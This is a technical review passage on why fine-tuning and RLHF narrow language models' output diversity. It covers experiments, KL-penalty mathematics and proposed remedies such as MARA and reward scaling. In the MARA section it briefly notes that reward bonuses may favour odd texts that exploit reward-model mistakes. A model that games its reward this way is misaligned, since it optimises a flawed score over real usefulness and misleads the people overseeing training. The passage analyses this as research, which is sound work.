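### Comparing SFT and RLHF directly

OpenAI had published little about how it trained these models, so outsiders couldn't trace a difference between them to one stage. Kirk and colleagues trained their own models. They made an SFT model by fine-tuning LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter base model from Meta, on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries. They then fitted a reward model to about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries and used PPO to train the SFT model against it, which produced the RLHF model. Any difference between the SFT and RLHF models therefore came from the last stage.

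The loss of per-input diversity described earlier appeared in both the wording of the summaries and their embeddings. A third measure, which uses a separate model to judge whether sentences from two summaries imply or contradict each other, showed no meaningful difference. This measure may be poorly suited to the task, since good summaries of the same post should agree. Results were similar for OPT, a second family of base models, at five sizes.

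Kirk and colleagues also tested the reward model without reinforcement learning. They drew 16 summaries of each post from the SFT model and kept the one with the highest score. Across different posts, these summaries were at least as varied as the SFT model's unselected ones, both in wording and as measured by embeddings. The RLHF model's summaries were slightly less varied. Selecting for a high reward therefore can't fully explain why RLHF made answers to different prompts more alike, and the reinforcement learning itself must have contributed.

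Strengthening the KL penalty lowered both performance and the variety of answers to each prompt. This was unexpected, because the penalty keeps the policy close to the SFT model, which was more varied. The effect can only hold over a limited range of penalty strengths (β), since a large enough penalty would keep the policy at the SFT model's distribution. Even so, a somewhat stronger penalty is not a dependable way to preserve variety.

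The study found clear results only for summaries. Early tests on general instructions showed no meaningful difference in variety between SFT and RLHF. The researchers suspect this is because their measures were designed for short texts. The study also used the SFT model as its baseline, so it can't show how much variety SFT had already removed.

*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) measures diversity after each step of a controlled training pipeline. It measures the diversity of next-token predictions and the diversity of finished outputs separately, and finds that SFT and reward-based training affect them differently.

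Other studies have traced the loss to different stages. Karouzos and colleagues cite work on story writing in which DPO caused the steepest drop in variety. On reasoning problems, *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found that SFT raised pass@1 while pass@k fell rapidly, and that later reinforcement learning did not restore pass@k. These studies used different training data as well as different methods, so the data might explain some of the disagreement.

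### Following Olmo 3 through its training

The Olmo 3 models are useful for testing this because their developers released the training data and a copy of the model, or checkpoint, from the end of every stage. Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 of these checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions on contested topics.

The checkpoints come from three lines of training that share a base model:

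- The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their SFT stage used about 2.3 million examples written by two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
- The Instruct models answer directly. Their SFT stage used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several versions of GPT.
- The six RL-Zero models skip SFT and DPO, and go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

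After SFT, the Think and Instruct models went through DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The main measure of variety is the average embedding distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between the 16 answers to a prompt. This distance fell from 0.32 for the base model to 0.12 for the final Think model and 0.11 for the final Instruct model. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

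| Models | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

The developers started Instruct's SFT from the Think model after its own SFT, when 62 percent of the variety had already gone. The second round of SFT, on broader data, restored some of it, so the −38 for Instruct is a partial recovery from −62. This is good evidence that imitation doesn't always narrow a model's answers, and that the examples matter a lot. Karouzos and colleagues suspect that two teacher models with similar habits gave the Think models too narrow a set of answers to copy.

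The study did not isolate the effect of the number of teachers, however. The Instruct data also left out the written reasoning and covered different tasks, and retraining a narrowed model may have its own effects. The results show that the stage at which variety is lost changes with the data, but not which feature of the data is responsible.

DPO removed more variety from the Instruct models than from the Think models, because the Instruct models had more left after SFT. On XSum, a set of news articles to summarise, the embedding distance fell from 0.45 for the base model to 0.28 after Instruct's SFT and 0.08 after its DPO. GPT-4.1 mini, acting as judge, preferred the model's summaries to the reference summaries 52 percent of the time before DPO and 94 percent after it. The Think models had reached a distance of 0.09 and a win rate of 96 percent after SFT. A second set of news articles showed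 the same pattern. So in news summaries, variety fell most at the stage where the model learned to write in a way the judge strongly preferred.

Reinforcement learning had a small effect on average but larger effects on some individual tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DPO increased the Instruct model's variety, and reinforcement learning then reduced it by an amount equal to 37 percent of the base model's variety.

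The RL-Zero models, which skipped SFT and DPO, kept nearly all their variety, but they also improved much less than the final Instruct and Think models. On GSM8K, the base model answered 56 percent of problems correctly at the first attempt. The RL-Zero models answered between 50 and 61 percent correctly, compared with 80 for the final Instruct model and 93 for the final Think model. Training that changes a model's behaviour only slightly will preserve most of its variety, so the RL-Zero result does not show that developers could skip SFT and DPO and still get the same improvement.

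#### Fewer errors or fewer alternatives?

Some of the lost variety consists of wrong answers, which are good to lose. To estimate how much, Karouzos and colleagues measured the embedding distance among all 16 answers and among only the correct ones, on six tasks with checkable answers. If training only removed errors, the distance among correct answers would stay the same.

On GSM8K, the distance among all answers fell from 0.172 for the base model to 0.051 for the final Think model. Among correct answers, it fell from 0.135 to 0.050. The second drop is about 70 percent as large as the first, so most of the loss came from correct solutions becoming more alike.

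The share of the lost variety that reflects real narrowing varied widely by task. Karouzos and colleagues put it at 83 percent on IFEval, which tests instructions with checkable requirements, and 57 to 64 percent on mathematics. On two sets of Python problems, it was 38 percent for MBPP and less than 10 percent for HumanEval. These shares are uncertain, because the averages in the paper's tables imply somewhat higher figures for mathematics and more than 60 percent for MBPP. The HumanEval figure is also weak evidence, because the base model solved so few of the problems that there were hardly any correct answers to compare.

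Even the base model's correct solutions on GSM8K were equivalent to only 1.7 different ones, so there was little variety to lose. Losing variety can still reduce the gain from majority voting. On a set of algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and a Think model with its reasoning switched off were both right about 49 percent of the time, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied. Majority voting over 16 answers added 15 points to the RL-Zero model's accuracy and 7 to the Think model's.

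#### Stories

Stories have no wrong answers, so removing wrong answers can't explain a loss of variety in them. For each writing prompt, the base model's 16 stories were equivalent to 6.9 different ones, the most of any task. The number fell to 2.6 for both the final Think and the final Instruct models. SFT caused most of this loss, lowering the number to 2.9 for Think and 3.2 for Instruct.

The stories also improved, according to GPT-4.1 mini, which preferred the final models' stories to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time. Most of that advantage was already there after SFT. However, the judge compared one story with another, so it could not detect that a model kept writing much the same story. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's variety, but the judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time.

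Between the base model and the final Think model, the stories became more varied in wording but more similar in content. The score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A study that measured only wording would have concluded that training increased variety.

#### Limits of the study

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether the Think models' answers were so similar because the models wrote out their reasoning. They had these models skip the reasoning and concluded that this never restored variety. That conclusion is too general, because their figures support it for mathematics and code but not for summaries. On summaries of Reddit posts, skipping the reasoning doubled the embedding distance from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The summaries also got much worse, so much of the added variety may have been poor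 writing.

The results come from one family of models at one size. They also cover only the final answers, because the researchers removed the Think models' reasoning before measuring. A model that reached the same answer through different reasoning could therefore look more collapsed than it was.

The biggest limit on what these results show about RLHF is that none of the models was trained with its classic form. Their preference training was DPO, and their reinforcement learning used no human ratings or KL penalty. Kirk and colleagues' experiments are closer to InstructGPT's recipe, but they are older and gave clear results only for summaries.

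### Too much training on verifiable rewards

The amount of training also matters, so the small loss in the RL-Zero models doesn't mean that verifiable rewards are harmless. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math on a set of mathematics problems. The model went through the set 20 times and attempted each problem eight times on each pass.

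Most of the benefit came in the first five passes. After that, the success rate on the training problems rose from 69 to 77 percent, but on separate test problems it stayed at about 72. On two harder benchmarks, the last 15 passes raised average pass@1 (the success rate with one attempt) only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) fell from 75.2 to 70.6.

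They attribute this to training mostly on problems the model could already solve. If one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds, and 1/8 is the true success rate, the chance that 256 attempts all fail is (7/8)^256, or about one in 700 trillion. Further training on that problem can't noticeably improve pass@256, but it can still make the model favour whichever correct solutions it already produces most often. By the end of the run, 64 percent of the training weight was on problems that the model got right at least seven times out of eight, up from 16 percent at the start.

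The argument is slightly too strong, because a single success may be luck. A model with a true success rate of 1 percent on a problem has about an 8 percent chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. Its pass@256 on that problem is about 92 percent, which leaves a little room for improvement.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues supports the general point. They trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, so the training could only make failed attempts less likely. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Training on problems with higher success rates lowered pass@256, and the drop grew with the success rate.

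They also found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in ordinary training, although more stopped being solvable. A falling pass@256 therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing new, contrary to what some researchers had argued. Like Lee and colleagues' results, these findings apply more directly to reasoning models than to RLHF.

### The chat format

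Some of the variety a trained model seems to have lost comes back when the prompt's format changes. Chat software normally wraps each request in a template, with special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five instruction-tuned models the same requests with and without this template, on nine tasks. Each model's weights were the same in both conditions.

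The answers were more varied without the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct completed short stories, for example, the average embedding distance was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. In another test, the researchers asked for a random news item 1,024 times. The headlines were overwhelmingly about science when the template was used, but also covered subjects such as sports, health and politics when it was removed.

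Replacing the special markers with meaningless ones or with the plain words "user" and "assistant" helped only a little. Asking the model to be creative usually helped less than removing the template. Raising the temperature increased variety both with and without the template, but by much less with it. These results fit the earlier observation that text-davinci-002 gave fairly even random numbers in a Python session but not when the same code appeared in a chat.

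This is probably because the models learned their narrow habits from examples in this format, so the format now triggers them. The narrowing still comes from training, but it affects some kinds of prompts more than others.

Removing the template also hurts performance, though. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on examples with the template, then tested it without one. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 39 to 24 percent, and its score for following instructions from 31 to 16 percent. Some of the extra variety probably came from answers that didn't do what the user asked.

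Leaving the template out of training as well avoided this problem. A model fine-tuned on the same kind of instructions without chat formatting scored 44 percent on GSM8K and 31 percent on following instructions. Its output was more varied than that of the model that used the template throughout, but the size of the gain depended on the prompts. The embedding distance rose from 0.42 to 0.53 on one set of story prompts, but only from 0.36 to 0.40 on another.

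The researchers also added unformatted text, similar to pretraining data, to the fine-tuning examples until it made up a third of the total. They still tested this model with the template. The distance on the same two sets of stories rose only from 0.42 to 0.43 and from 0.36 to 0.38. This resembles InstructGPT's use of pretraining text, but the researchers mixed the text in during SFT, so the results don't show what the same text would do during reinforcement learning.

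## Why does maximising a reward narrow the distribution?

Reinforcement learning can narrow the range of a model's answers even when the reward model is accurate and the training works as intended. A reward model scores one response at a time, so a policy that always gives the best response gets a higher average reward than one that also gives slightly worse responses. The KL penalty counteracts this, but how much variety it preserves depends on its strength, β.

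### Maximising the reward alone

Without a penalty, the objective for a given prompt is the average reward, Σ π(y) r(y), where the policy's probability π(y) weights the reward r(y) of each response. This average is highest when all the probability is on responses with the highest reward, because any probability on a lower-reward response brings it down.

Even a tiny difference in scores has this effect. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) give the example of two responses, one of which 51 percent of people prefer. An accurate reward model would score the more popular response about 0.04 higher. The policy that maximises the reward would then always give that response, even though 49 percent of people prefer the other.

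Korbak, Perez and Buckley call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022). They point out that better exploration would not prevent it, because a policy that had tried every possible response would still settle on the best one. They also argue that the full distribution is useful even when a user wants only one answer, because it shows how uncertain the model is and makes majority voting possible.

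If several responses tie for the highest score, a policy that always gives the same one scores as well as a policy that alternates between them. The objective therefore neither rewards nor penalises variety among those responses.

### What the KL penalty changes

With the penalty, the objective for one prompt is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

Both sums run over all responses, so they combine into one:

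J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) ] )

The expression in square brackets is not a probability distribution, because it doesn't sum to one. Dividing it by its sum, Z, gives one that does:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

In terms of π*, the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL( π ‖ π* )

Z does not depend on the policy. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π and π* are identical, so π* is the policy that maximises the objective. It is therefore the target of training, whichever algorithm the developers use.

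Suppose a reference model suggests coffee 50 percent of the time, tea 30 percent and cocoa 20 percent when asked for a drink. The reward model scores tea 0.1 higher than the other two, which means people would prefer tea to either of the others about 52.5 percent of the time. The table shows the target distribution at different values of β, with the effective number of choices in the last column.

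| β | Coffee (%) | Tea (%) | Cocoa (%) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50.0 | 30.0 | 20.0 | 2.63 |
| 1 | 48.5 | 32.1 | 19.4 | 2.66 |
| 0.1 | 33.0 | 53.8 | 13.2 | 2.40 |
| 0.05 | 17.1 | 76.0 | 6.9 | 1.63 |
| 0.02 | 1.1 | 98.5 | 0.4 | 1.03 |

Training barely changes the answers at β = 1, but at β = 0.02 the model almost always outputs "tea", although people only slightly prefer it.

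The change is this steep because reward differences are log odds of preference, so dividing them by β raises the odds to the power 1/β. At β = 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used, the odds are raised to the twentieth power. If one response is preferred to another by 60 to 40, or odds of 1.5, the ratio of their probabilities becomes about 3,300 times what it was in the reference model. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves a similar result for groups of people who disagree. Standard RLHF and DPO amplify the majority's preference by several orders of magnitude.

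#### Training as Bayesian updating

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula for π* as Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior distribution describing what someone believes before seeing the evidence. Multiplying the prior by how well each possibility fits the evidence, then rescaling, gives the posterior distribution. Here the reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence from the reward, and π* is the posterior. They argue that this explains why RLHF can keep much of the original model's fluency and diversity, and they credit the penalty rather than the reward maximisation. Reinforcement learning without the penalty degenerates, while some methods that minimise a divergence without using reinforcement learning work well.

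The mathematics is correct, but a posterior can still be very narrow. Since exp(r/β) equals exp(r) raised to the power 1/β, setting β to 0.02 is like counting the same piece of evidence fifty times. Counting one score that slightly favours tea fifty times does not justify the strong conclusion that fifty independent judgements would. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β. The account therefore explains how a penalty can preserve variety, but it does not establish whether a particular penalty will do so.

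### When good answers score the same

Dividing one response's target probability by another's cancels Z, which leaves a simple rule for any two responses:

log( π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) ) = log( π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β

If the two rewards are equal, the last term is zero at every value of β, so the target keeps the reference model's proportions. This matters most for verifiable rewards, where every correct answer usually scores 1 and every wrong one 0.

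Suppose a base model solves a problem by algebra in 30 percent of its attempts and by geometry in 2 percent, and fails in the other 68 percent. At β = 0.1, the target contains almost no failures, with about 94 percent of the probability on algebra and 6 percent on geometry. Geometry is now three times as common, but algebra is still 15 times as common as geometry. Lowering β further would remove the few remaining failures without changing that ratio.

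GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) call a target distribution multimodal if it gives every high-reward response a high probability. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, they show that common settings often produce targets that are not multimodal. This happens, for example, when a weak KL penalty is combined with slightly different rewards, or when responses have equal rewards but very different probabilities under the reference model. In both cases, even a perfect optimiser would produce a narrow model. Any bias towards familiar answers in the human ratings would add to the imbalance already in the reference model.

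When two responses differ in both reward and reference probability, which one is more likely in the target depends on β. They are equally likely when β equals the difference in their rewards divided by the difference in their log reference probabilities. For coffee and tea this happens at β ≈ 0.2, where each has 42 percent. Coffee is more likely above that value because its reference probability is higher, and tea is more likely below it because its reward is higher. GX-Chen and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation with 100 possible outputs. The rule predicted that the most likely output would change at β ≈ 0.132, and the change occurred between 0.15 and 0.10.

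A stronger penalty therefore doesn't always increase variety. In the drinks example, the effective number of choices falls from 2.69 at β = 0.3 to 2.66 at β = 1. This drop is too small to explain why Kirk and colleagues found less variety with stronger penalties.

The equal-reward result also can't fully explain why pass@k falls. In the exact target, every correct solution is at least as likely as it was in the reference model, because the added probability comes from the failures, so pass@k on the training problems could never fall. Yet Chen and colleagues found that pass@256 on test problems fell during long training on verifiable rewards. Some of that loss must come from how training proceeds, or from how learning one problem affects the model's answers to others.

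### Other penalties

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. RLHF normally uses the reverse KL, which averages over the policy's responses. The forward KL averages over the reference model's responses, and becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to anything the reference model might write. Textbooks therefore describe the reverse KL as "mode-seeking" and the forward KL as "mass-covering". *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) follows this view and proposes replacing the reverse KL to protect pass@k.

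GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the textbook description applies mainly to models that are too simple for their target. A single bell curve fitted to two peaks will cover one peak under the reverse KL and stretch over both under the forward KL. A flexible model can match both peaks under either. They also prove that adding a forward KL penalty to a reward is not the same as minimising a forward KL to some fixed target. When the reference model can already produce a top-scoring response, the optimum is instead

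π(y) = β π_ref(y) / ( Λ − r(y) )

where Λ is a number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to one. Responses with equal rewards again keep their reference proportions. With unequal rewards the forward penalty is gentler but doesn't prevent collapse. In the drinks example it gives tea 87 percent at β = 0.02, compared with 98.5 under the reverse KL. At β = 0.001 it gives tea more than 99 percent.

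Rewarding entropy directly is another option. The KL penalty already does this in part, because

−KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = H(π) + Σ π(y) log π_ref(y)

where H is the entropy, here in natural logarithms. The first term favours spread, and the second favours responses that the reference model considers likely. Both have the same strength, β. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* proposes giving them separate strengths.

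If developers add an entropy bonus of strength η to the usual penalty, GX-Chen and colleagues show that the target becomes proportional to

π_ref(y)^( β/(β+η) ) · exp( r(y) / (β+η) )

When η equals β, the exponent on the reference probability is one half, so the 15-to-1 advantage of algebra over geometry shrinks to about 4 to 1. The bonus therefore reduces the imbalance between equally good answers, but it also weakens the effect of the reward and shrinks the advantage that the reference model gives sensible text over nonsense.

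#### Possible but not likely

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula for π* to reach the opposite conclusion, that KL and entropy regularisation prevent mode collapse. If the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability, π* does too, because an exponential is always positive. The paper concludes from this that the model cannot collapse to one response or a few.

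The proof is valid, but it only shows that every response remains possible. This is true of language models whatever their training, because softmax gives every token a probability above zero. In the drinks example at β = 0.001, cocoa is still possible, but the chance of getting anything but tea is about one in 10^43, so no user will ever see it. The disagreement with GX-Chen and colleagues is about the meaning of "collapse", and their definition is much closer to what users notice.

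### Changing the rewards to equalise good answers

If the target is too narrow, developers can choose a different one. GX-Chen and colleagues do this with Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which changes the rewards of good responses and leaves the rest of the algorithm alone. It sets a threshold for what counts as good. Among the good responses in a batch, it takes the one that the reference model considers most likely as an anchor, z. Every good response y then receives the reward

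r(z) + β ( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) )

The bonus exactly cancels the reference model's preference, so all good responses have the same probability in the new target. In the example with two methods, algebra is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1. At β = 0.1, the bonus adds 0.1 × ln 15, or about 0.27, to geometry's reward. The target then splits correct answers evenly between the two methods.

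The researchers first tried MARA by asking the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 for a random whole number, either 1 or 2, and rewarding any valid reply. With an ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up giving only one number in all but one of the runs, usually 1, which it had already favoured before training. With MARA, the model learned in many runs to give the two numbers almost equally often and still earned the full reward.

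They then trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model Qwen3 on real chatbot requests, using a reward model. They tested it on the purpose-written prompts from Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, and a second reward model scored its answers. GRPO and RLOO are common training algorithms that compare each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

| Training | Test reward | Different answers in ten | Embedding distance |
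|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA with reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA with forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA improved the test reward, and the forward version also produced noticeably more distinct answers. The reverse version's gain was about the size of the standard error, roughly 0.25. Neither version improved embedding distance. The ordinary algorithms reduced the number of distinct answers very little, so this experiment is a weaker test of preventing severe collapse than the one with two numbers.

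In a third test, on models that design drug molecules, MARA found 6,834 distinct high-scoring molecules on one task, compared with 6,569 for the standard method. MARA did not improve a broader measure of how different the molecules' structures were.

MARA's design has two weaknesses. It equalises the probability of whole responses rather than ideas, so an idea that the model can express in a thousand ways gets a thousand times the probability of an idea it can express in only one. It also gives its largest bonuses to responses that score well but to which the reference model assigns very low probability. Some of these will be valuable rare answers, but others may be odd texts that exploit mistakes in the reward model, and the KL penalty is meant to discourage such texts.

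### Matching how people's preferences divide

Xiao and colleagues instead want the model's answers to questions of taste or opinion to be divided in the same proportions as people's preferences, which they call preference matching. If 60 percent of people prefer tea to coffee, the model should suggest tea in 60 percent of the cases where it suggests one of the two.

Standard RLHF does not generally match people's preferences. Even at β = 1, the target odds are the odds from people's preferences multiplied by the reference model's odds. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer tea to coffee, which is odds of 1.5, but the reference model suggests coffee nine times as often as tea. The odds for tea are then 1.5 × 1/9, so the trained model suggests it only 14 percent of the time. If the reference model suggests coffee 99 times as often, the figure is 1.5 percent. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme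 case preference collapse, where the model almost never gives an answer that many people prefer. They also show that replacing the KL penalty with other divergences of the same general family does not remove the reference model's bias.

These results are proved on the assumption that the reward model describes people's preferences accurately, the language model can represent any distribution, and training finds the exact optimum. Strictly, the probability of a response is zero only if the reference model already gave it zero.

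Xiao and colleagues also looked for the extreme case in practice. They sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and from a smaller model, OPT-1.3B, and calculated how the reference model divided its probability between the two responses. The reference model often gave nearly all of the probability to one response, while the reward model's preferences were more balanced. They suggest that differences in length may be responsible. If each token has a probability of one half, a particular 20-token response is about a million times as likely as a particular 40-token response. This ratio doesn't measure how often the model expresses the opinion in either response, because many other responses express the same opinion. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that RLHF suppresses minority opinions in practice.

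Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of strength 1. They prove that, under the same assumptions, this achieves preference matching, and that no other kind of penalty or bonus does, apart from additions that don't change the optimum. But it failed when they applied it directly. The smaller model's text became nonsense, with a perplexity of about 2,300 compared with 7 under standard RLHF. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step.) This is probably because meaningless strings vastly outnumber sensible ones. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion strings of just two tokens, so even if each meaningless string has a tiny probability, together they can outweigh all good answers.

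The working version therefore applies the entropy bonus only where the reference probability is above a threshold, and the KL penalty elsewhere. It brought the models' preferences between pairs of responses closer to the reward model's, with the divergence falling from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT. However, the Llama model's entropy also fell, from 1.05 to 0.79, so the closer match did not bring more variety. Its average response grew from 108 tokens to 254, just below the highest average in the experiments, 256. Because length strongly affects the probabilities being compared, some of the improvement may reflect responses of more similar length.

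### How collapse develops during training

The target is where training would end if it worked perfectly, but real training stops early and learns from a limited number of samples. In the experiment with the numbers 1 and 2, both numbers earned the same reward, so the target kept the starting model's ratio between them at every value of β. But the ordinary runs each ended up producing one number almost every time, and it was not always the same one. The runs can't all have reached the target, so the training process itself must have removed some of the variety.

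#### Common answers get more reinforcement

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. They study a simplified model with one logit for each possible outcome, such as a final answer, and no KL penalty. Training continuously adjusts the logits in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. The advantage a of an outcome is its reward minus the policy's current average reward. The logit of outcome i then changes at the rate p_i · a_i, where p_i is its probability, and the log of the ratio between two outcomes changes at the rate

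p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

The probability appears in the rate because a policy can only learn from outcomes it samples. If it samples one good outcome more often than another, it also reinforces that outcome more often.

Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra in 50 percent of attempts, by geometry in 30 percent, and fails in 20 percent. A correct solution earns 1 and a failure 0, so the average reward is 0.8 and both methods have an advantage of 0.2. The logit for algebra rises at a rate of 0.10 and the logit for geometry at 0.06, so the model increasingly favours algebra over geometry even though both methods earn the same reward.

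Under these equations, algebra's share of the correct solutions rises from 62.5 percent at the start to about 79 percent when failures have fallen to 1 percent, and to about 90 percent when they have fallen to 0.1 percent. It eventually approaches 100 percent, but the process keeps slowing down because the advantage of a correct solution shrinks as failures become rare. If no failures are left, every outcome earns the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the ratio stops changing.

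Sinha and colleagues' theorem describes training without a KL penalty, so it does not fully support their conclusion that collapse is inevitable whatever the exploration strategy or regularisation. A KL penalty changes the objective by reducing the reward for a response as it becomes more common than it was under the reference model. With exact updates, the policy then moves towards π*, not towards a single outcome. Even without a penalty, the policy may remain far from collapse. The RL-Zero versions of Olmo 3 had no KL penalty and kept 93 percent of their base model's variety.

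Still, if random sampling favours one of two numbers early in training, a weak penalty does little to restore the balance. At β = 0.001, going from an even split to 99.9 percent for one number raises the penalty by less than 0.001 units of reward. This would explain why the runs with 1 and 2 collapsed.

#### Dividing the reward by the probability

Sinha and colleagues propose cancelling the extra reinforcement by dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability. They prove that, in their simplified model, the policy then converges to probabilities proportional to the rewards, provided no reward is negative. Two solutions with equal rewards therefore end up equally common, however rare one was at first.

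In practice the probabilities are unknown, so the method estimates them from a group of samples. If 12 of 16 attempts reach one valid answer and 4 reach another, it divides the first answer's reward by 0.75 and the second's by 0.25. Sinha and colleagues added this method to GRPO and trained the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on three kinds of puzzle with many valid answers. They measured the percentage of all valid answers that the model found through repeated sampling.

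| Puzzle | GRPO | GRPO with scaled rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Causal diagrams | 16.0 | 43.9 |
| Three-dimensional block structures | 31.6 | 90.0 |
| Logical expressions | 9.5 | 60.7 |

These are large gains, and GRPO had a KL penalty in this comparison. But the result on causal diagrams ranged from 17.6 to 43.9 percent depending on the number of samples in a group and the lower limit on the estimated probabilities. The figure in the table comes from the best of these settings.

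The method would be hard to use in ordinary RLHF. It needs a way to recognise when two samples reach the same outcome, which is easy for a logical expression but not for a story. If every story in a group counts as different, all the estimated probabilities are equal and the scaling doesn't favour rarer ideas. A reward model's scores also have no natural zero. If coffee, tea and cocoa score 0, 0.1 and 0, probabilities proportional to reward would give tea 100 percent. Adding 1 to every score leaves people's predicted preferences the same but reduces tea to 35 percent. Sinha and colleagues also note that their method doesn't apply directly to PPO with a learned estimate of future reward, the kind of algorithm InstructGPT used.

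#### Reinforcing the same action again and again

The earlier blog post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* (TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn, 2023) attributes the problem to PPO's estimate of what the policy usually earns, which PPO compares with each reward. In the post's example, a model continues "We had a" with either "wedding", which earns 1, or "party", which earns 0.5. The estimate starts at 0 and is always reset to the latest reward.

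The policy starts with "wedding" and "party" equally likely. It samples "wedding", receives a reward 1 higher than expected, and raises the probability of "wedding" to 73 percent. It then samples "party", receives a reward 0.5 below the updated estimate, and makes "party" less likely, which raises "wedding" to 82 percent. The estimate also falls to 0.5, so the next "wedding" again receives a higher reward than expected, and its probability rises to 88 percent. This cycle can repeat forever, so a fixed difference in reward reinforces "wedding" without limit.

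Their alternative keeps a separate reward estimate for each action. Once the estimate for "wedding" reaches its actual reward of 1, choosing "wedding" again doesn't reinforce it further. The probabilities settle at about 62 percent for "wedding" and 38 percent for "party". In this simple setting, the method adds each action's reward to its original logit once, which gives the same result as a KL penalty with β = 1.

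One reader replied that the fluctuating estimate is not the real cause of collapse, and the mathematics supports this. Even with a perfectly accurate estimate, PPO without a penalty would move towards "wedding" alone, because that maximises the average reward. Another reader objected that collapse is sometimes desirable. For example, a model choosing between saving a life and committing murder should put no probability on murder.

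The experimental evidence for the alternative is thin. TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn trained a very small language model to play the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. PPO quickly learned to alternate between cooperating and defecting, which was the best strategy in their version of the game. The alternative method did not collapse onto one strategy, but its results varied between runs and seemed to drift towards choosing at random, which would preserve variety only because the model had failed to learn. They also hoped to compare the two methods on larger pretrained models in a text adventure, but the models never learned to play it. By the time the post appeared, the one who developed the theory had come to think that RLHF was less responsible for mode collapse in language models than he had believed when he wrote it.

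## Do human ratings themselves favour typical answers?

People often prefer text that sounds familiar. If raters show this preference when comparing a model's answers, the reward model will learn to give higher scores to the kind of answer that was already likely under the base model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this preference typicality bias and argue that it is a fundamental cause of mode collapse. Their data provide fairly convincing evidence that people's preferred answers tend to be more typical, but much less evidence of how far this preference narrows the range of a model's answers.

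### How the bias sharpens a distribution

The hypothesis draws on psychology. People tend to like things more after seeing them often, and they tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues measure an answer's familiarity by its log-probability under the base model, because a base model learns to predict a huge amount of ordinary text. They write the reward as

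r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness, α is the strength of the bias, and ε is noise that is the same for every answer to a prompt. The target of training, π*, is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). The bias contributes exp((α/β) log π_ref) to this, which is π_ref raised to the power α/β. The noise cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, which leaves

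π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp( r_true(x, y) / β ), where γ = 1 + α/β

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". If two answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for both, so the odds between them under the target are the reference model's odds raised to the power γ.

Suppose two jokes are equally funny, and the reference model tells the more familiar one 60 percent of the time and the other 40 percent. The table shows how the target changes this split.

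| α/β | Exponent γ | Familiar joke (%) | Other joke (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 60.0 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 69.2 | 30.8 |
| 5 | 6 | 91.9 | 8.1 |
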